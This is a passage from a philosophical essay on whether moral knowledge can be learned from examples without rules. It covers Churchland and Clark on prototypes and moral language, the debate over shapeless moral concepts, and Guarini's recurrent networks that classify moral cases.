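Every distance in B is half the corresponding distance in A, so the two networks arrange the acts in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units across networks. They found that the distances in one network correlated strongly with those in another.

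This answers the complaint that comparison is impossible, at least for networks that have learned the same task. It is less clear that matching distances amount to shared moral concepts. If a network judges cases as a decent person would, and we reverse the sign of every connection to its output unit, it will approve of whatever it used to condemn, but the distances between its hidden patterns will stay the same. By Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the two versions have the same concepts. In a way that seems right, because a good con man also has to know what honesty looks like. But it means two people can have identical spaces of prototypes and still want opposite things.

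### Which prototypes are right?

Even if everyone shared the same prototypes and acted on them, the prototypes might be bad. Virginia Held, in *Whose Agenda?* (1996), objects to letting cognitive science set the agenda for ethics, because explaining how people come to hold moral views doesn't establish which views they should hold.

Churchland concedes much of this. He writes that a complete theory of the brain would explain how physicists think about stars without being a theory of stars, and that in the same way it would not be a theory of justice. In *Rules* he says that he isn't trying to derive moral rules from neuroscience. But he also holds that moral learning produces knowledge. On his view, scientists learn to navigate the natural world and everyone learns to navigate the social world, and people can do either well or badly.

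Churchland's account has difficulty saying what counts as learning morality well. He says that children who grow up in very deprived surroundings may learn quickly, but that they learn a "thoroughly twisted" set of prototypes, which works to some extent where they live but fails them in society at large. If failing in society at large makes prototypes twisted, then a boy who grew up among slave owners and learned their ways had excellent prototypes, and an abolitionist in the same town, who offended everybody, had poor ones. Churchland would not accept that, so he needs a standard other than getting along with the people nearby.

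Churchland argues that moral prototypes change over centuries as people discover what it is like to live by them. Since the Enlightenment, he says, legislatures and courts have compared different ways of living and corrected some of their mistakes. He thinks they do for morality what laboratories and journals do for science. Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who otherwise has much in common with Churchland, calls this view naively optimistic. Flanagan compares moral knowledge to the strategies of plants and animals in an ecosystem, where many different ways of living succeed, each in its own niche, and none is best overall.

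Churchland replies to Flanagan that science and ethics use the same machinery in the brain and similar institutions outside it, so moral progress is "no less possible and no less likely than scientific progress". This doesn't follow. Johannes Kepler used the same brain to work out the orbits of the planets and to cast horoscopes for the wealthy, but only his astronomy made progress, because he could correct it by observing the planets. A slave-owning society may run for centuries without any comparable sign of error, unless somebody counts the suffering of the slaves as one, which is already a moral judgement. Churchland may be right that there has been moral progress, and the end of legal slavery is a good example, but we don't know this from his theory of learning. Learning doesn't guarantee moral progress in an artificial network either, because its prototypes will be as good or as bad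 as the verdicts it learned from.

### The case against rules

So far the theory offers an alternative to rules without showing that anyone needs one. Churchland gives several arguments in *Rules* that morality is not based on rules. He uses "rule" to mean something a person could state in a language, and he argues against the idea that people behave well by consulting a list of such statements.

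Churchland begins with animals. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions have no language, yet they live in orderly groups whose young have to learn what the adults will tolerate. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for taking food from an infant, and may give the food back. Lions hunt together and share the kill, apart from some squabbling over the best parts. Churchland calls this distributive justice, which overstates what the lions do. The examples show that a complicated social order can exist without stated rules. They don't show whether an animal could understand a promise, or a patient's right to keep his illness private, and the dispute about codes depends on cases of that kind.

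His most striking evidence is a relative he calls Aunt Betty, who had global aphasia after a stroke and could neither produce nor understand language in any form. She could still drive, shop, cook dinner and follow a football game. She also comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly at lunch. If she could no longer understand a rule, she can't have been following one when she shared out the pastries.

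Aunt Betty's case suggests that an adult can exercise some ordinary moral skills without putting anything into words. But the evidence is a family memory rather than a clinical study, and sharing pastries is not a hard case. She had also spent most of her life with language before the stroke, so rules might have been essential while she was learning to be fair, even if she no longer needed them once she had learned.

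A patient known to neurologists as EVR shows something like the reverse. He was a respected accountant and a faithful husband until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140 afterwards, but within six months he had lost his job for gross irresponsibility and made a series of ruinous financial decisions, and his wife divorced him. Churchland explains that the operation had cut the link between EVR's reasoning and the emotional reactions, such as anxiety, that normally hold people back. The case counts against the idea that good conduct only requires knowing rules and being clever enough to apply them, though it is evidence for the importance of emotion at least as much as for prototypes.

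Churchland also tells the story of a congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse, saying they were the foundation of morality. When the comedian Stephen Colbert asked him to name them, he could name only three. Churchland argues that the man was presumably decent all the same, so he can't have been relying on a memorised list. But rules may still fit the behaviour of people who can't state them, as they do with grammar.

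The argument from skill is more substantial. A basketball coach can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but the novice won't learn from this how to spot the chance, which may last half a second, or how to get the ball past a defender. Even 10,000 such rules would be no use to a player who had to search through them during the game. Concert pianists and chess masters can't put what they know into instructions either. Churchland thinks moral competence is a skill of this kind, acquired slowly through practice.

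Chess, however, is a problem for him if the question is whether a moral code could exist. As he says, programmers did write rules for playing chess, and in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue used such rules to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov didn't play that way, and no human could. So rules that an expert has never followed can match or surpass the expert's skill, and the same might be true of a moral code. It may matter that a chess program has a clear aim, checkmate, so its programmers can test any rule against it, whereas people disagree about what a moral code should achieve.

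Churchland's last argument is that a brain that checked rules one after another would be too slow to recognise an emotion in a few tenths of a second, as people do. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess program that looks ahead two moves for each side has to consider 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and one that looks ahead four moves each has to consider hundreds of billions. A computer can complete a search like this because it performs many millions of steps a second, whereas no cyclic process in the brain runs faster than about 100 times a second.

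But a brain need not check rules one after another. Churchland stresses that it performs trillions of small operations at once, so it could test a situation against thousands of rules at the same moment. His argument rules out only a slow serial search, which is roughly what conscious reasoning with rules would be, and leaves open the possibility that the brain applies rules in parallel and outside awareness. Also, not all moral decisions are quick. A nurse wondering whether to telephone a patient's daughter may have all afternoon to consult a rule, if there is a good one.

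### What language adds

Churchland described stateable rules as the "pale and partial reflection" of a person's moral character. Clark disagrees in *Word and Action* (in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized*, edited by Campbell and Hunter, 2000). He accepts that a trained brain holds far more moral knowledge than any maxim can express, but he thinks it a mistake to judge a maxim by how much of that knowledge it captures. By that standard, he says, a rake and a plough would be poor reflections of our ability to farm, when they are in fact tools that let farmers work ground they couldn't work by hand.

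Clark had first made the case in a 1996 chapter, *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving*. His opponents included Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus as well as Churchland. The Dreyfus brothers thought that maxims help beginners, and that an expert who falls back on principles has regressed to an earlier stage. Clark replied that this treats moral thinking as something each person does alone, whereas much of it consists of groups of people with different needs trying to find a policy they can all accept. When a country debates euthanasia, a doctor can't transfer what her neurons have learned to a patients' association. She has to say in a sentence or two what she thinks matters most, hear what the others think, and try again, until they reach something most of them can accept. Short, general statements make this possible, and experts need them as much as beginners do.

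In *Word and Action*, Clark goes further and argues that words help people acquire moral skills in the first place. Learning procedures that start without special knowledge of a subject tend to find only fairly superficial regularities in their data. Describing the data in new terms can reveal deeper ones. In poker, 9-10-jack-queen-king and 10-jack-queen-king-ace are different hands, but a player who knows the word "straight" can give both the same label and easily see the resemblance. Clark thinks that words like "promise", "duty" and "right" help people see similar patterns in social life. A child who learns these words gets ways of grouping events that earlier generations worked out through slow trial and error.

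Clark's main experimental evidence comes from chimpanzees. Researchers trained chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two cups, and another token with pairs that don't match, such as a cup and a shoe. These chimpanzees could then solve the harder problem of judging whether the relation within one pair of objects was the same as the relation within another. Chimpanzees without this training could not learn to do this. Clark's explanation is that each pair now calls up the image of a token, so the animal only has to decide whether two imagined tokens are alike.

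The experiment's task is far simpler than understanding a promise, but it does show how a label can make an otherwise invisible pattern easy to learn. A learner who had only seen people nod, sign forms, hesitate and give in might never have grouped these as signs of more or less consent without hearing other people use the word. In the boxing example, somebody had already done this grouping and scored each act for consent. Guarini's network had similar help, because its inputs stood for phrases that people had already chosen to describe each case.

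The chimpanzee evidence supports Clark's claims about words better than his claims about rules, because learning from the label "promise" is different from being guided by the principle "keep your promises". Clark does argue that maxims are useful in private thought as well as in public discussion. Putting an idea into words keeps it stable, so a person can come back to it, look at it from another side and notice what it conflicts with. The philosopher Bruce Hunter objects that people might use moral language to assess one another without ever using it to decide what to do. Clark answers that people assess themselves too. Someone who asks how she would feel if somebody else did what she is planning, or whether it would be cowardly, is using standards learned from public criticism to control her own next step.

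Clark gives principles a role in moral thought without defending codes. On his account, trained judgement works with a maxim such as "respect the patient's wishes", and nobody can reach a verdict from it without recognising what the patient wishes and what would count as respecting those wishes. A person can therefore agree with Clark that moral thought needs principles and with McDowell that no set of them will replace judgement.

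### Churchland's reply and Clark's answer

Churchland's reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), appeared in the same volume. He calls Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat", and agrees that a theory of moral thought that described only the brain would leave out something vital. He says that people transfer some of their thinking to the world around them, as schoolchildren do when they add large numbers on paper instead of in their heads, and that moral rules, arguments and laws help in the same way.

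But Churchland insists that this role is very different from the one philosophers have traditionally given to moral rules. They supposed that a good person has internalised the rules and that the rules produce the person's behaviour. In the version of the reply printed in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland argues that people can't use a rule until they can reliably recognise the things it is about, so "Don't steal" is no help to a child who can't recognise stealing.

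A child can learn to recognise stealing a banana by watching what makes other children angry. Insider trading and breach of copyright seem different, because nobody could recognise them without first learning some rules about shares or about who may copy what. Clark's point about labels applies best to such abstract wrongs, and Churchland's to the simple ones that children learn first, so each may be right about a different stage of moral education.

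Churchland credits language with letting people accumulate advice about living together over many lifetimes, discuss how to apply it, and identify and punish violations consistently. He compares the laws in the Book of Exodus with the legal system of a modern country. Exodus prescribes death for anyone who curses a parent and, by his reading, has no rule about looking after children. Modern law regulates banks, drug trials and school curriculums, and many of the practices it regulates could not exist without it. He considers this real moral progress, but thinks nearly all of it has been in institutions. He thinks the moral character of the average North American today is probably little better than that of somebody in the ancient Levant.

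This is a large concession, because if most moral progress is in laws and institutions, then most of it depends on stated rules. Those rules may still not amount to a code, since judges have to decide what they require. But the concession is hard to reconcile with calling rules a pale reflection of moral knowledge.

Clark's answer, *Making Moral Space* (2000), begins with what he and Churchland agree on. Both think that the brain works by transforming one pattern of activity into another, in a way that no set of sentences could capture, and that people share this skilful pattern recognition with most other intelligent animals. Clark finds it harder to say where they still disagree, but he thinks it concerns the role of moral talk and what morality and moral progress are.

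In his earlier essay, in Campbell and Hunter's collection, Clark thinks that people partly create the structure of the social world by talking about it, whereas Churchland writes as though that structure were definite and moral learning gradually got it right. Clark compares the process to finance. Traders begin by exchanging things like soybeans, then invent contracts to deliver soybeans at a later date, then options to buy those contracts, and each invention gives them something new to trade well or badly. Moral terms can work in the same way. Clark mentions an American legal dispute in which people began to describe the right to refuse life-prolonging treatment as a "right to die". If the new name catches on, it suggests an argument for assisted suicide that the old one did not.

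Churchland agrees that laws create new practices, so he and Clark disagree mainly about where this leads. Churchland expects progress to continue, and hopes that neuroscience will eventually replace much of the everyday psychology that courts and schools now rely on. Clark expects societies to keep exploring different possibilities, each limited by the vocabulary it started with. He grants only that human flourishing puts some constraint on all of them. The details of how neurons work don't show which forecast is right.

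Churchland and Clark agree that training can group the acts people call kind, or those they call cruel, in one region of a space. Neither asks in these essays whether the acts must already have something in common. Dancy, who also appeals to prototypes, thinks they need not.

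## Whether learning from examples requires a common pattern

A child who hears people call a handful of acts cruel soon applies the word to new acts. The child may have noticed something that the old and new acts have in common, which a network could presumably notice too. But some philosophers think that moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the acts falling under them have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Margaret Little points out that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of somebody who is easily hurt, or neglecting to invite a friend to a party. A spinal tap also causes pain but isn't cruel, and Little thinks nobody can say what the difference is without using the concept of cruelty.

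If a moral concept is shapeless, meaning that the cases it applies to share no non-moral pattern, then a network seems to have nothing to learn, since its inputs are only numbers that encode a case. Dancy, however, cites networks to explain how a person could learn a shapeless concept.

### The outsider argument

The idea of shapelessness comes from McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, rather than beliefs about moral facts. McDowell attacks a version on which a speaker who calls an act "courageous" does two separable things. The speaker detects a feature that the act has regardless of what anyone values, and takes a favourable attitude to that feature.

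If the two abilities are separable, somebody could have the first without the second. McDowell therefore imagines an outsider observing a close-knit moral community. The outsider need not share the community's admiration for the acts it calls courageous. McDowell's question is whether the outsider could predict which new acts the members will call courageous without even trying to understand why they admire them. He thinks this implausible. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning in detail. In simplified form it runs:

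1. If non-cognitivism is true, every moral concept that people genuinely apply, as opposed to merely using it to let off steam, picks out a natural kind.
2. If a concept picks out a natural kind, an outsider could in principle learn to predict its use.
3. For at least one genuine moral concept, no outsider could do this.
4. So non-cognitivism is false.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that at least one moral concept picks out no natural kind, whatever we think of non-cognitivism.

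Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* (2010) supports premise 3 with an example. Suppose an outsider decides that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in a hospital room full of crying babies, and who resolutely slaps each one to quieten it, meets the description, but nobody would call him courageous. If the outsider adds that the act mustn't be inappropriately foolish or demeaning, he needs the community's values to judge what is inappropriate. This is a good objection to that description of courage, but it doesn't show that every longer description would fail.

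R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, rejected premise 3. He thought that someone who cared nothing for kindness could still recognise the qualities that other people call kind, and could predict that they would use the word for somebody with very similar qualities. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes there is a set of purely descriptive qualities to extrapolate from, which is the point in dispute. Hare also underestimates what McDowell allows the outsider. Bernard Williams, who developed the argument further, held that an observer can anticipate a community's use of a word without sharing its values, provided the observer can grasp the word's point in imagination.

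Gerald Lang pointed out a different weakness in Premise 2. McDowell's own discussion of number series implies that past examples never determine how to continue. An outsider who knew only the past uses of a word might therefore go wrong even if the word did pick out a natural kind. Croom answers that Lang has misread the argument, and that outsiders fail because they lack a sense of which features are apt. Croom may be right about why they fail, but if outsiders could fail with shapely concepts too, we can't infer from their failure that a concept is shapeless.

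### Funny jokes and old trees

Simon Blackburn, who gave shapelessness its name, replied to McDowell in the same volume. He is a non-cognitivist, but he rejects premise 1. He sees no reason to expect everything people find funny to share a single feature, and he thinks they can still use the word "funny" consistently. Consistency requires, he writes, that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". A woman who laughs at one joke about a bishop and is offended by another ought to be able to find some difference between them, but she doesn't need a theory of what all funny jokes share.

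Blackburn's clearest examples of shapeless concepts are "funny", "gross" and "divine". He thinks "courageous" and "cruel" have a shape, since everybody knows roughly what sort of conduct they describe. He also points out that a concept with a shape is easier to teach, so we should expect most of a community's working moral vocabulary to have one.

In *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), Väyrynen distinguishes two claims. The weak claim is that no non-moral similarity among cruel acts is part of the meaning of "cruel". The strong claim is that cruel acts share no such similarity at all, not even one that people could discover only by long inquiry. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. For example, people in 1700 could not have learned from the meaning of "water" that it was H₂O, but samples of water still had that in common. A learner would have no pattern to find only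 if the strong claim were true.

Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong claim in the literature. McDowell says only that he is removing a prejudice against it. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the claim is true for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that it is also false for all we know. The strong claim also doesn't follow if the pattern is too complicated for anyone to put into words or even to think, because there would still be a pattern.

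People are usually persuaded of shapelessness because no non-moral description seems to capture everything a moral concept covers. Sharing chocolate with a child who longs for it may be kind, but refusing may be kinder if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder after all if somebody has just hurt her feelings. But Väyrynen points out that many other concepts behave like this. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms. Biologists classify anatomical structures that persist when the genes and processes that produce them change, so a molecular description may not capture what the structures share. The difficulty of defining "kind" therefore doesn't indicate anything peculiar to morality.

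Some apparent shapelessness may come from mixing up contexts. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, so no single age threshold fits everything people call old, but a simple threshold works when the conversation is only about redwoods. Väyrynen suggests that "selfish" works similarly. In a given context it might mean preferring some happiness for yourself to at least ten more units of happiness for others, which anyone can understand without the word "selfish". The suggestion helps less when people disagree about where the threshold should be, as they often do. It still matters for training a network. If the examples include judgments of what is generous for a millionaire and for a pauper, but the inputs omit who is rich, the judgments will look far more arbitrary than they are.

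### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked the strong claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which first appeared in 2000. They took shapelessness to be the core of particularism and argued that it would make moral words impossible to learn. In outline:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases.
2. They then apply it to new cases, and do so competently.
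3. They could do this only if they had latched on to a pattern that connects the old cases with the new ones, even if nobody can state it.
4. So right acts do have a pattern in common, and the moral is not shapeless.

The conclusion is compatible with the uncodifiability thesis, because no person may be able to write the pattern down as a rule. But it counts against the view that there is no pattern.

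Premise 3 is plausible because, without a pattern, a learner could not reliably do better than chance on new cases. Suppose somebody labels acts "right" or "wrong" by tossing a coin for each. A learner with a good memory could repeat every label in the training set. But it would get only about 50 of 100 new acts correct, because the labelled acts carry no information about the next toss. Its chance of getting 90 or more correct would be far below one in a billion. So when people do much better than chance on new moral cases, some features of the cases must be connected with the verdicts.

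McDowell could accept this and deny that the connecting pattern is non-moral. He might say that what cruel acts have in common is their cruelty, which a person with the right upbringing can see. Jackson, Pettit and Smith further argue against this that predication supervenes on nature. Roughly, the word "right" can't apply to one act and not to another unless the acts differ in what they are like. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* (2013) that this argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

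Tsu's conclusion seems correct, because supervenience doesn't guarantee a common pattern. Three right acts and three wrong ones form nine pairs of one right act and one wrong one. Supervenience guarantees some non-moral difference within each pair, but it doesn't guarantee that any two pairs share the same difference. McDowell made a similar point in 1981. However long a list we make of the acts that a moral word applies to, described in non-moral terms, those terms may give us no way to group exactly those acts together.

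We can always turn a list of right acts into a description by joining the items with "or", so that an act is right if it is this one, or that one, or the next. This disjunction fits every listed case, but someone who had memorised it could not use it to judge a case that wasn't on the list. So the argument from patterns has to rest on the fact that people learn to judge new cases, and supervenience adds little to it.

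### Dancy's appeal to networks

Dancy considers the same challenge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). His critics say that we acquire moral concepts from instances, so the instances must resemble one another in ways that only a believer in principles can accept. Dancy replies that this doesn't follow. According to Blomberg, Dancy appeals to neural networks and prototype theories of concepts to argue that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. He returns to the suggestion in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

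Prototypes do help Dancy with one version of the challenge, on which every instance of a concept must have some feature in common. Imagine that a learner's prototype of a good friend has four features: she keeps secrets, visits when you are ill, tells you unwelcome truths and makes you laugh. Anyone with at least two of the four is close enough to count. Maria keeps secrets and visits when you are ill, while Tom tells you unwelcome truths and makes you laugh. Both count as good friends for this learner, though they share none of the four features.

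The learner has still found a pattern, which in this example we can state as "any two of the four". Maria and Tom satisfy this same condition in different ways. Prototypes would refute the claim that all right acts share an ingredient, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith need only a pattern, and a rule about distance from a prototype is one.

Dancy's holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for one act and against another, leads to a similar result. But the promise-breaking example that Jackson, Pettit and Smith use does not require holism. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide it was right. Finally we learn that many more people later died as a result, and think it was wrong again. We can reproduce these verdicts by giving each feature a fixed value. If the broken promise always counts −1, the life saved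 +5 and the later deaths −20, the running totals are −1, +4 and −16.

Illegality is harder, if Dancy is right that it can change sides. Let i be 1 when an act is illegal and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 when the act protests against a law that intrudes on private life. Suppose illegality counts against ordinary acts and in favour of such protests, by the same amount. No fixed weight on i can do this, but the following formula can:

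contribution of illegality = −i + 2·i·p

Let i be 1 if an act is illegal and p be 1 if it protests against a particular target, with each 0 otherwise. The formula 2ip − i then gives −1 for ordinary law-breaking, +1 for the illegal protest, and 0 for any legal act. A network can learn to produce these values if one of its hidden units becomes active only when i and p are both 1. It can therefore handle a reason that counts against one act and in favour of another without anyone giving it a principle, much as Dancy hoped. But the formula is general, and it depends only on whether the act was illegal and what it was protesting against.

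Larger networks are no different. A trained network calculates its verdicts from its inputs, so the set of cases it classifies as permissible always has an exact numerical description, although that description may run to thousands of terms. Networks are therefore an awkward choice for Dancy, because they may well be examples of learning without principles, but they can't be examples of learning to pick out a set of cases that has no non-moral description. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini also raises concerns about Dancy's suggestion, based on networks trained to classify moral cases.

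### Several patterns or one

A defender of shapelessness can still deny that every exact description picks out a real similarity. Suppose a network learns to classify torture, promise-breaking and queue-jumping as wrong. It may represent them as three clusters far apart in its similarity space. It would then classify a new broken promise correctly because that case resembles earlier broken promises, and the new case need not resemble torture in any way that affects the classification.

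The network's success would then show that there are similarities within each cluster, but leave open whether anything unites all three. Premise 3 of the argument from patterns is that a pattern connects old cases with new ones. To infer that all right acts, or all wrong ones, share a pattern, we have to assume that the same pattern connects the cases every time.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that "belongs to cluster one, two or three" is also a pattern. There is little reason to dispute this when there are only three clusters, since anyone could learn them. But if wrongness needed a new cluster for nearly every case, the description would be little better than a list. Generalisation is some evidence against that possibility. A network has a fixed number of weights, so if it keeps correctly classifying new and varied cases, far more than it could store individually, it must be relying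 on something much shorter than a list of them.

The cluster example should also worry particularists, because shapelessness, even if true, would not show that morality has no principles. Väyrynen notes that even if nothing unites all the acts of a moral kind, several principles could still hold, other things being equal, one for each way of belonging to that kind. Breaking a promise would be wrong, other things being equal, and so would jumping a queue. Ross's list of duties has roughly this form.

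### Patterns that explain nothing

The inference in the other direction is also doubtful. Suppose all forged banknotes, and only those, glow under ultraviolet light. A shopkeeper with a lamp could sort them without a mistake. But a note is forged because somebody other than the central bank printed it, not because it glows.

A network might learn to detect wrongdoing in a similar way. If people had tried to hide most of the wrong acts in its training cases, secrecy would predict the verdicts very well. But secrecy isn't what makes embezzlement wrong, and planning a surprise party in secret isn't wrong at all. Dancy and his opponents expect a moral principle to specify what makes acts right or wrong, or at least what counts for or against them. A pattern in how people use the word "wrong" need not do that, even if it predicts every verdict correctly.

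Väyrynen gives a philosophical example of the same gap. Somebody could believe that all and only intrinsically good things increase utility and still deny that being good is the same as increasing utility. If the first belief were true, goodness would have a non-moral shape, but a person who knew this would not yet know what goodness is.

How much this helps particularism depends on which version of particularism is meant. Tsu, like Jackson, Pettit and Smith, discusses a version that requires shapelessness, so a single non-moral pattern in all right acts would refute it. If particularism is only the claim that moral judgement needs no true principles about reasons, it could survive the discovery of such a pattern, provided the pattern didn't explain why the acts were right. Dancy would do better to rely on this second version, because he could then accept that a network has found a pattern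 and still ask how the pattern bears on anyone's reasons.

### Explaining a network's success

Suppose a network trained on people's verdicts about cruelty classifies 90 out of 100 new cases as careful people do. Suppose also that half the cases are cruel, so it couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time, and that its inputs describe the cases in plainly non-moral terms. If the descriptions used words like "betrays" or "humiliates", whoever wrote them would already have done part of the moral classification.

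Jackson, Pettit and Smith can readily explain the 90 successes by saying that cruel acts have a pattern and the network has found most of it. They also need to explain the ten failures, which more examples might remove. But the strong claim of shapelessness concerns every case to which "cruel" correctly applies, including cases unlike any so far. A regularity could cover 90 per cent of one test set even if no regularity covered all those cases.

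Dancy has to grant that the verdicts in the test were connected with non-moral features, because otherwise the network would have scored about 50. But he can reply that the connection may hold only for the kinds of case in the test. If all of them came from hospital wards, a network might do well by relying on features whose moral significance is quite different in a prison or a family. To show that this is more than a possibility, he would need cases outside the usual range on which people agree and the network fails, and the failures would have to continue as the training examples became more varied.

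The result poses the most difficulty for McDowell's outsider argument. The network has the community's past verdicts and makes no attempt to understand why the community condemns cruelty, so it is the outsider he described, yet it predicted most of the new verdicts. He can't reply, as he did about the scientist who predicts the pupil's next number, that predicting a verdict is different from seeing that it is correct, because in 1981 he was asking whether an outsider could predict the verdicts. He could say that the network has come to grasp the point of the word by learning from thousands of verdicts, but then grasping the point would require much less than Williams's imaginative observer had to do. His better reply is that he doubted only whether an outsider could always succeed, and that he would expect the network to fail on some concept or in some unfamiliar case.

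A perfect score would not show that the network can recognize cruelty, because the people who supplied the verdicts can be mistaken. If everyone in a town thinks that tormenting new apprentices is harmless fun, a network that matches the town's verdicts every time has found a pattern in how the town uses the word "cruel", and has learned the town's mistake along with it.

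## Guarini's neural networks for classifying moral cases

In a series of papers from 2006 to 2016, Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini writes in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he does this to understand how human beings reason about ethics. He leaves building robots for nursing homes and battlefields to others, and his networks are far too small to run one.

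### The first network

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, examined whether a neural network without moral principles could classify new cases as permissible or impermissible, and whether it could reclassify a case, as people do when a comparison with other cases changes their minds. His simulations suggested that a network could do some classification, but he found reclassification "more problematic".

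Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes how Guarini trained the network on 22 very short cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, and the target verdict was "permissible". In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, and the target was "impermissible". Guarini then gave the network 38 more cases, and it was "relatively good" at classifying them. Without a percentage, we can't tell how good that was. A network that had learned only to look for saved lives might do well on cases like these.

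The network's classifications also depended on its training cases. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in those cases, with the same verdicts, the network could acquire a bias for or against one sex. If Jill did most of the killing in self-defence, for example, the name "Jill" would predict that an act was permissible. The training procedure only reduces errors, so it cannot exclude a morally irrelevant feature that happens to predict the right answers.

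It isn't clear who supplied the verdicts. Graff writes that the network learned from the moral intuitions of 60 college students. Wallach mentions no students, and the 22 training cases and 38 test cases add up to 60, so Graff may have mistaken the number of cases for a number of people. Depending on who supplied the verdicts, a correct answer could mean agreement with the typical student or with one philosopher.

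### The Moral Case Classifier

By the time of *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini was using simple recurrent networks, which take in a case one phrase at a time. His main network, the Moral Case Classifier, has 8 inputs, 24 hidden units, and 24 context units that serve as its memory. He couldn't get it to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) builds its cases from 18 phrases: two people (Jack and Jill), two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocents. Each case has the form agent, action, agent, then any motives, then any consequences. Every training case had at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases had none.

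After each phrase, the context units receive a copy of the 24 hidden values, and they feed it back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. If x(t) is the phrase at step t, h(t) the hidden values and y(t) the output, then

h(t) = F(x(t), h(t−1))

y(t) = G(h(t))

where F and G are the functions that the weights determine. The hidden values after the last phrase therefore depend on the whole case.

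Guarini compared two ways of training this network. In straight training, the target output stays at 0 until the case is complete. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case while it is still coming in. The following made-up case shows the difference:

| Phrase | Target in straight training | Target in subcase training |
|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | 0 |
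| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| many innocents suffer | −1 | −1 |

Some networks that couldn't learn the task by straight training learned it by subcase training, and when both methods worked, subcase training was always faster. This is probably because subcase training shows how each new phrase affects the verdict, whereas straight training provides only a final verdict, from which the network has to learn which of five phrases mattered.

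Subcase training gives the network more verdicts to learn from than there are cases, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. It encourages the network to treat a case as a sum of parts, each of which may push the verdict one way or the other. Guarini later finds that the network does treat cases this way, but this may be partly a result of how he trained it.

The most detailed results are in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), where Guarini reports the simulations with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. He gives no overall accuracy, but he reports the verdicts on 66 test cases that involve escaping from an imposed burden. The network gave all 66 the verdicts its training called for.

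### Killing to escape a burden

Those cases come from Thomson's argument about the violinist. Many people think that the person whose kidneys he is using may disconnect himself. Some of them also think that abortion is wrong even when the pregnancy results from rape. They distinguish the two cases by saying that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. Thomson thought the two cases similar enough to deserve the same verdict.

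Guarini trained the network to give the verdicts that such people begin with, without taking a side himself. Four training cases had somebody allowing another person to die, with the result that they were free of an imposed burden, and their target was "permissible". Four more had somebody killing with the same result, and their target was "impermissible". The test set contained 33 cases of each kind. The network classed all 33 cases of allowing to die as permissible and all 33 killings as impermissible. (In one passage Guarini writes as if killing to escape a burden came out permissible, but the outputs he reports are all impermissible.)

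Guarini then looked at where the network had placed these cases in its similarity space. His example, case C, stands for ending a very difficult pregnancy after rape. In it, Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from an imposed burden, and as a result she is free from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy. The network classed C as impermissible, but its internal representation of C was closer, by Guarini's measure, to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

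That measure is Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out a group is. Arriving ten minutes late is unusual for a train and ordinary for a party guest, although it is the same ten minutes. Similarly, a case may be a long way from the average of a varied group and still fit in, while a smaller gap would set it apart from a tight one. For a case x and a group with average m,

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

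where S is the group's covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within the group and how the coordinates vary together. When they vary independently, we can calculate D² by dividing each squared difference by the group's variance on that coordinate and adding up the results.

Here is an invented example with two coordinates instead of 24. The permissible cases average (−3, 2), with a variance of 4 on each coordinate. The impermissible cases average (2, 0), with variances of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second. The new case is at (1, 2).

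| | Squared straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| To the permissible cases | 16 + 0 = 16 | 16/4 + 0/4 = 4 |
| To the impermissible cases | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1/1 + 4/0.25 = 17 |

The new case is closer to the impermissible group by straight-line distance but closer to the permissible group by Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis result is mainly due to the second coordinate, on which the impermissible cases hardly vary and the new case is well outside their range.

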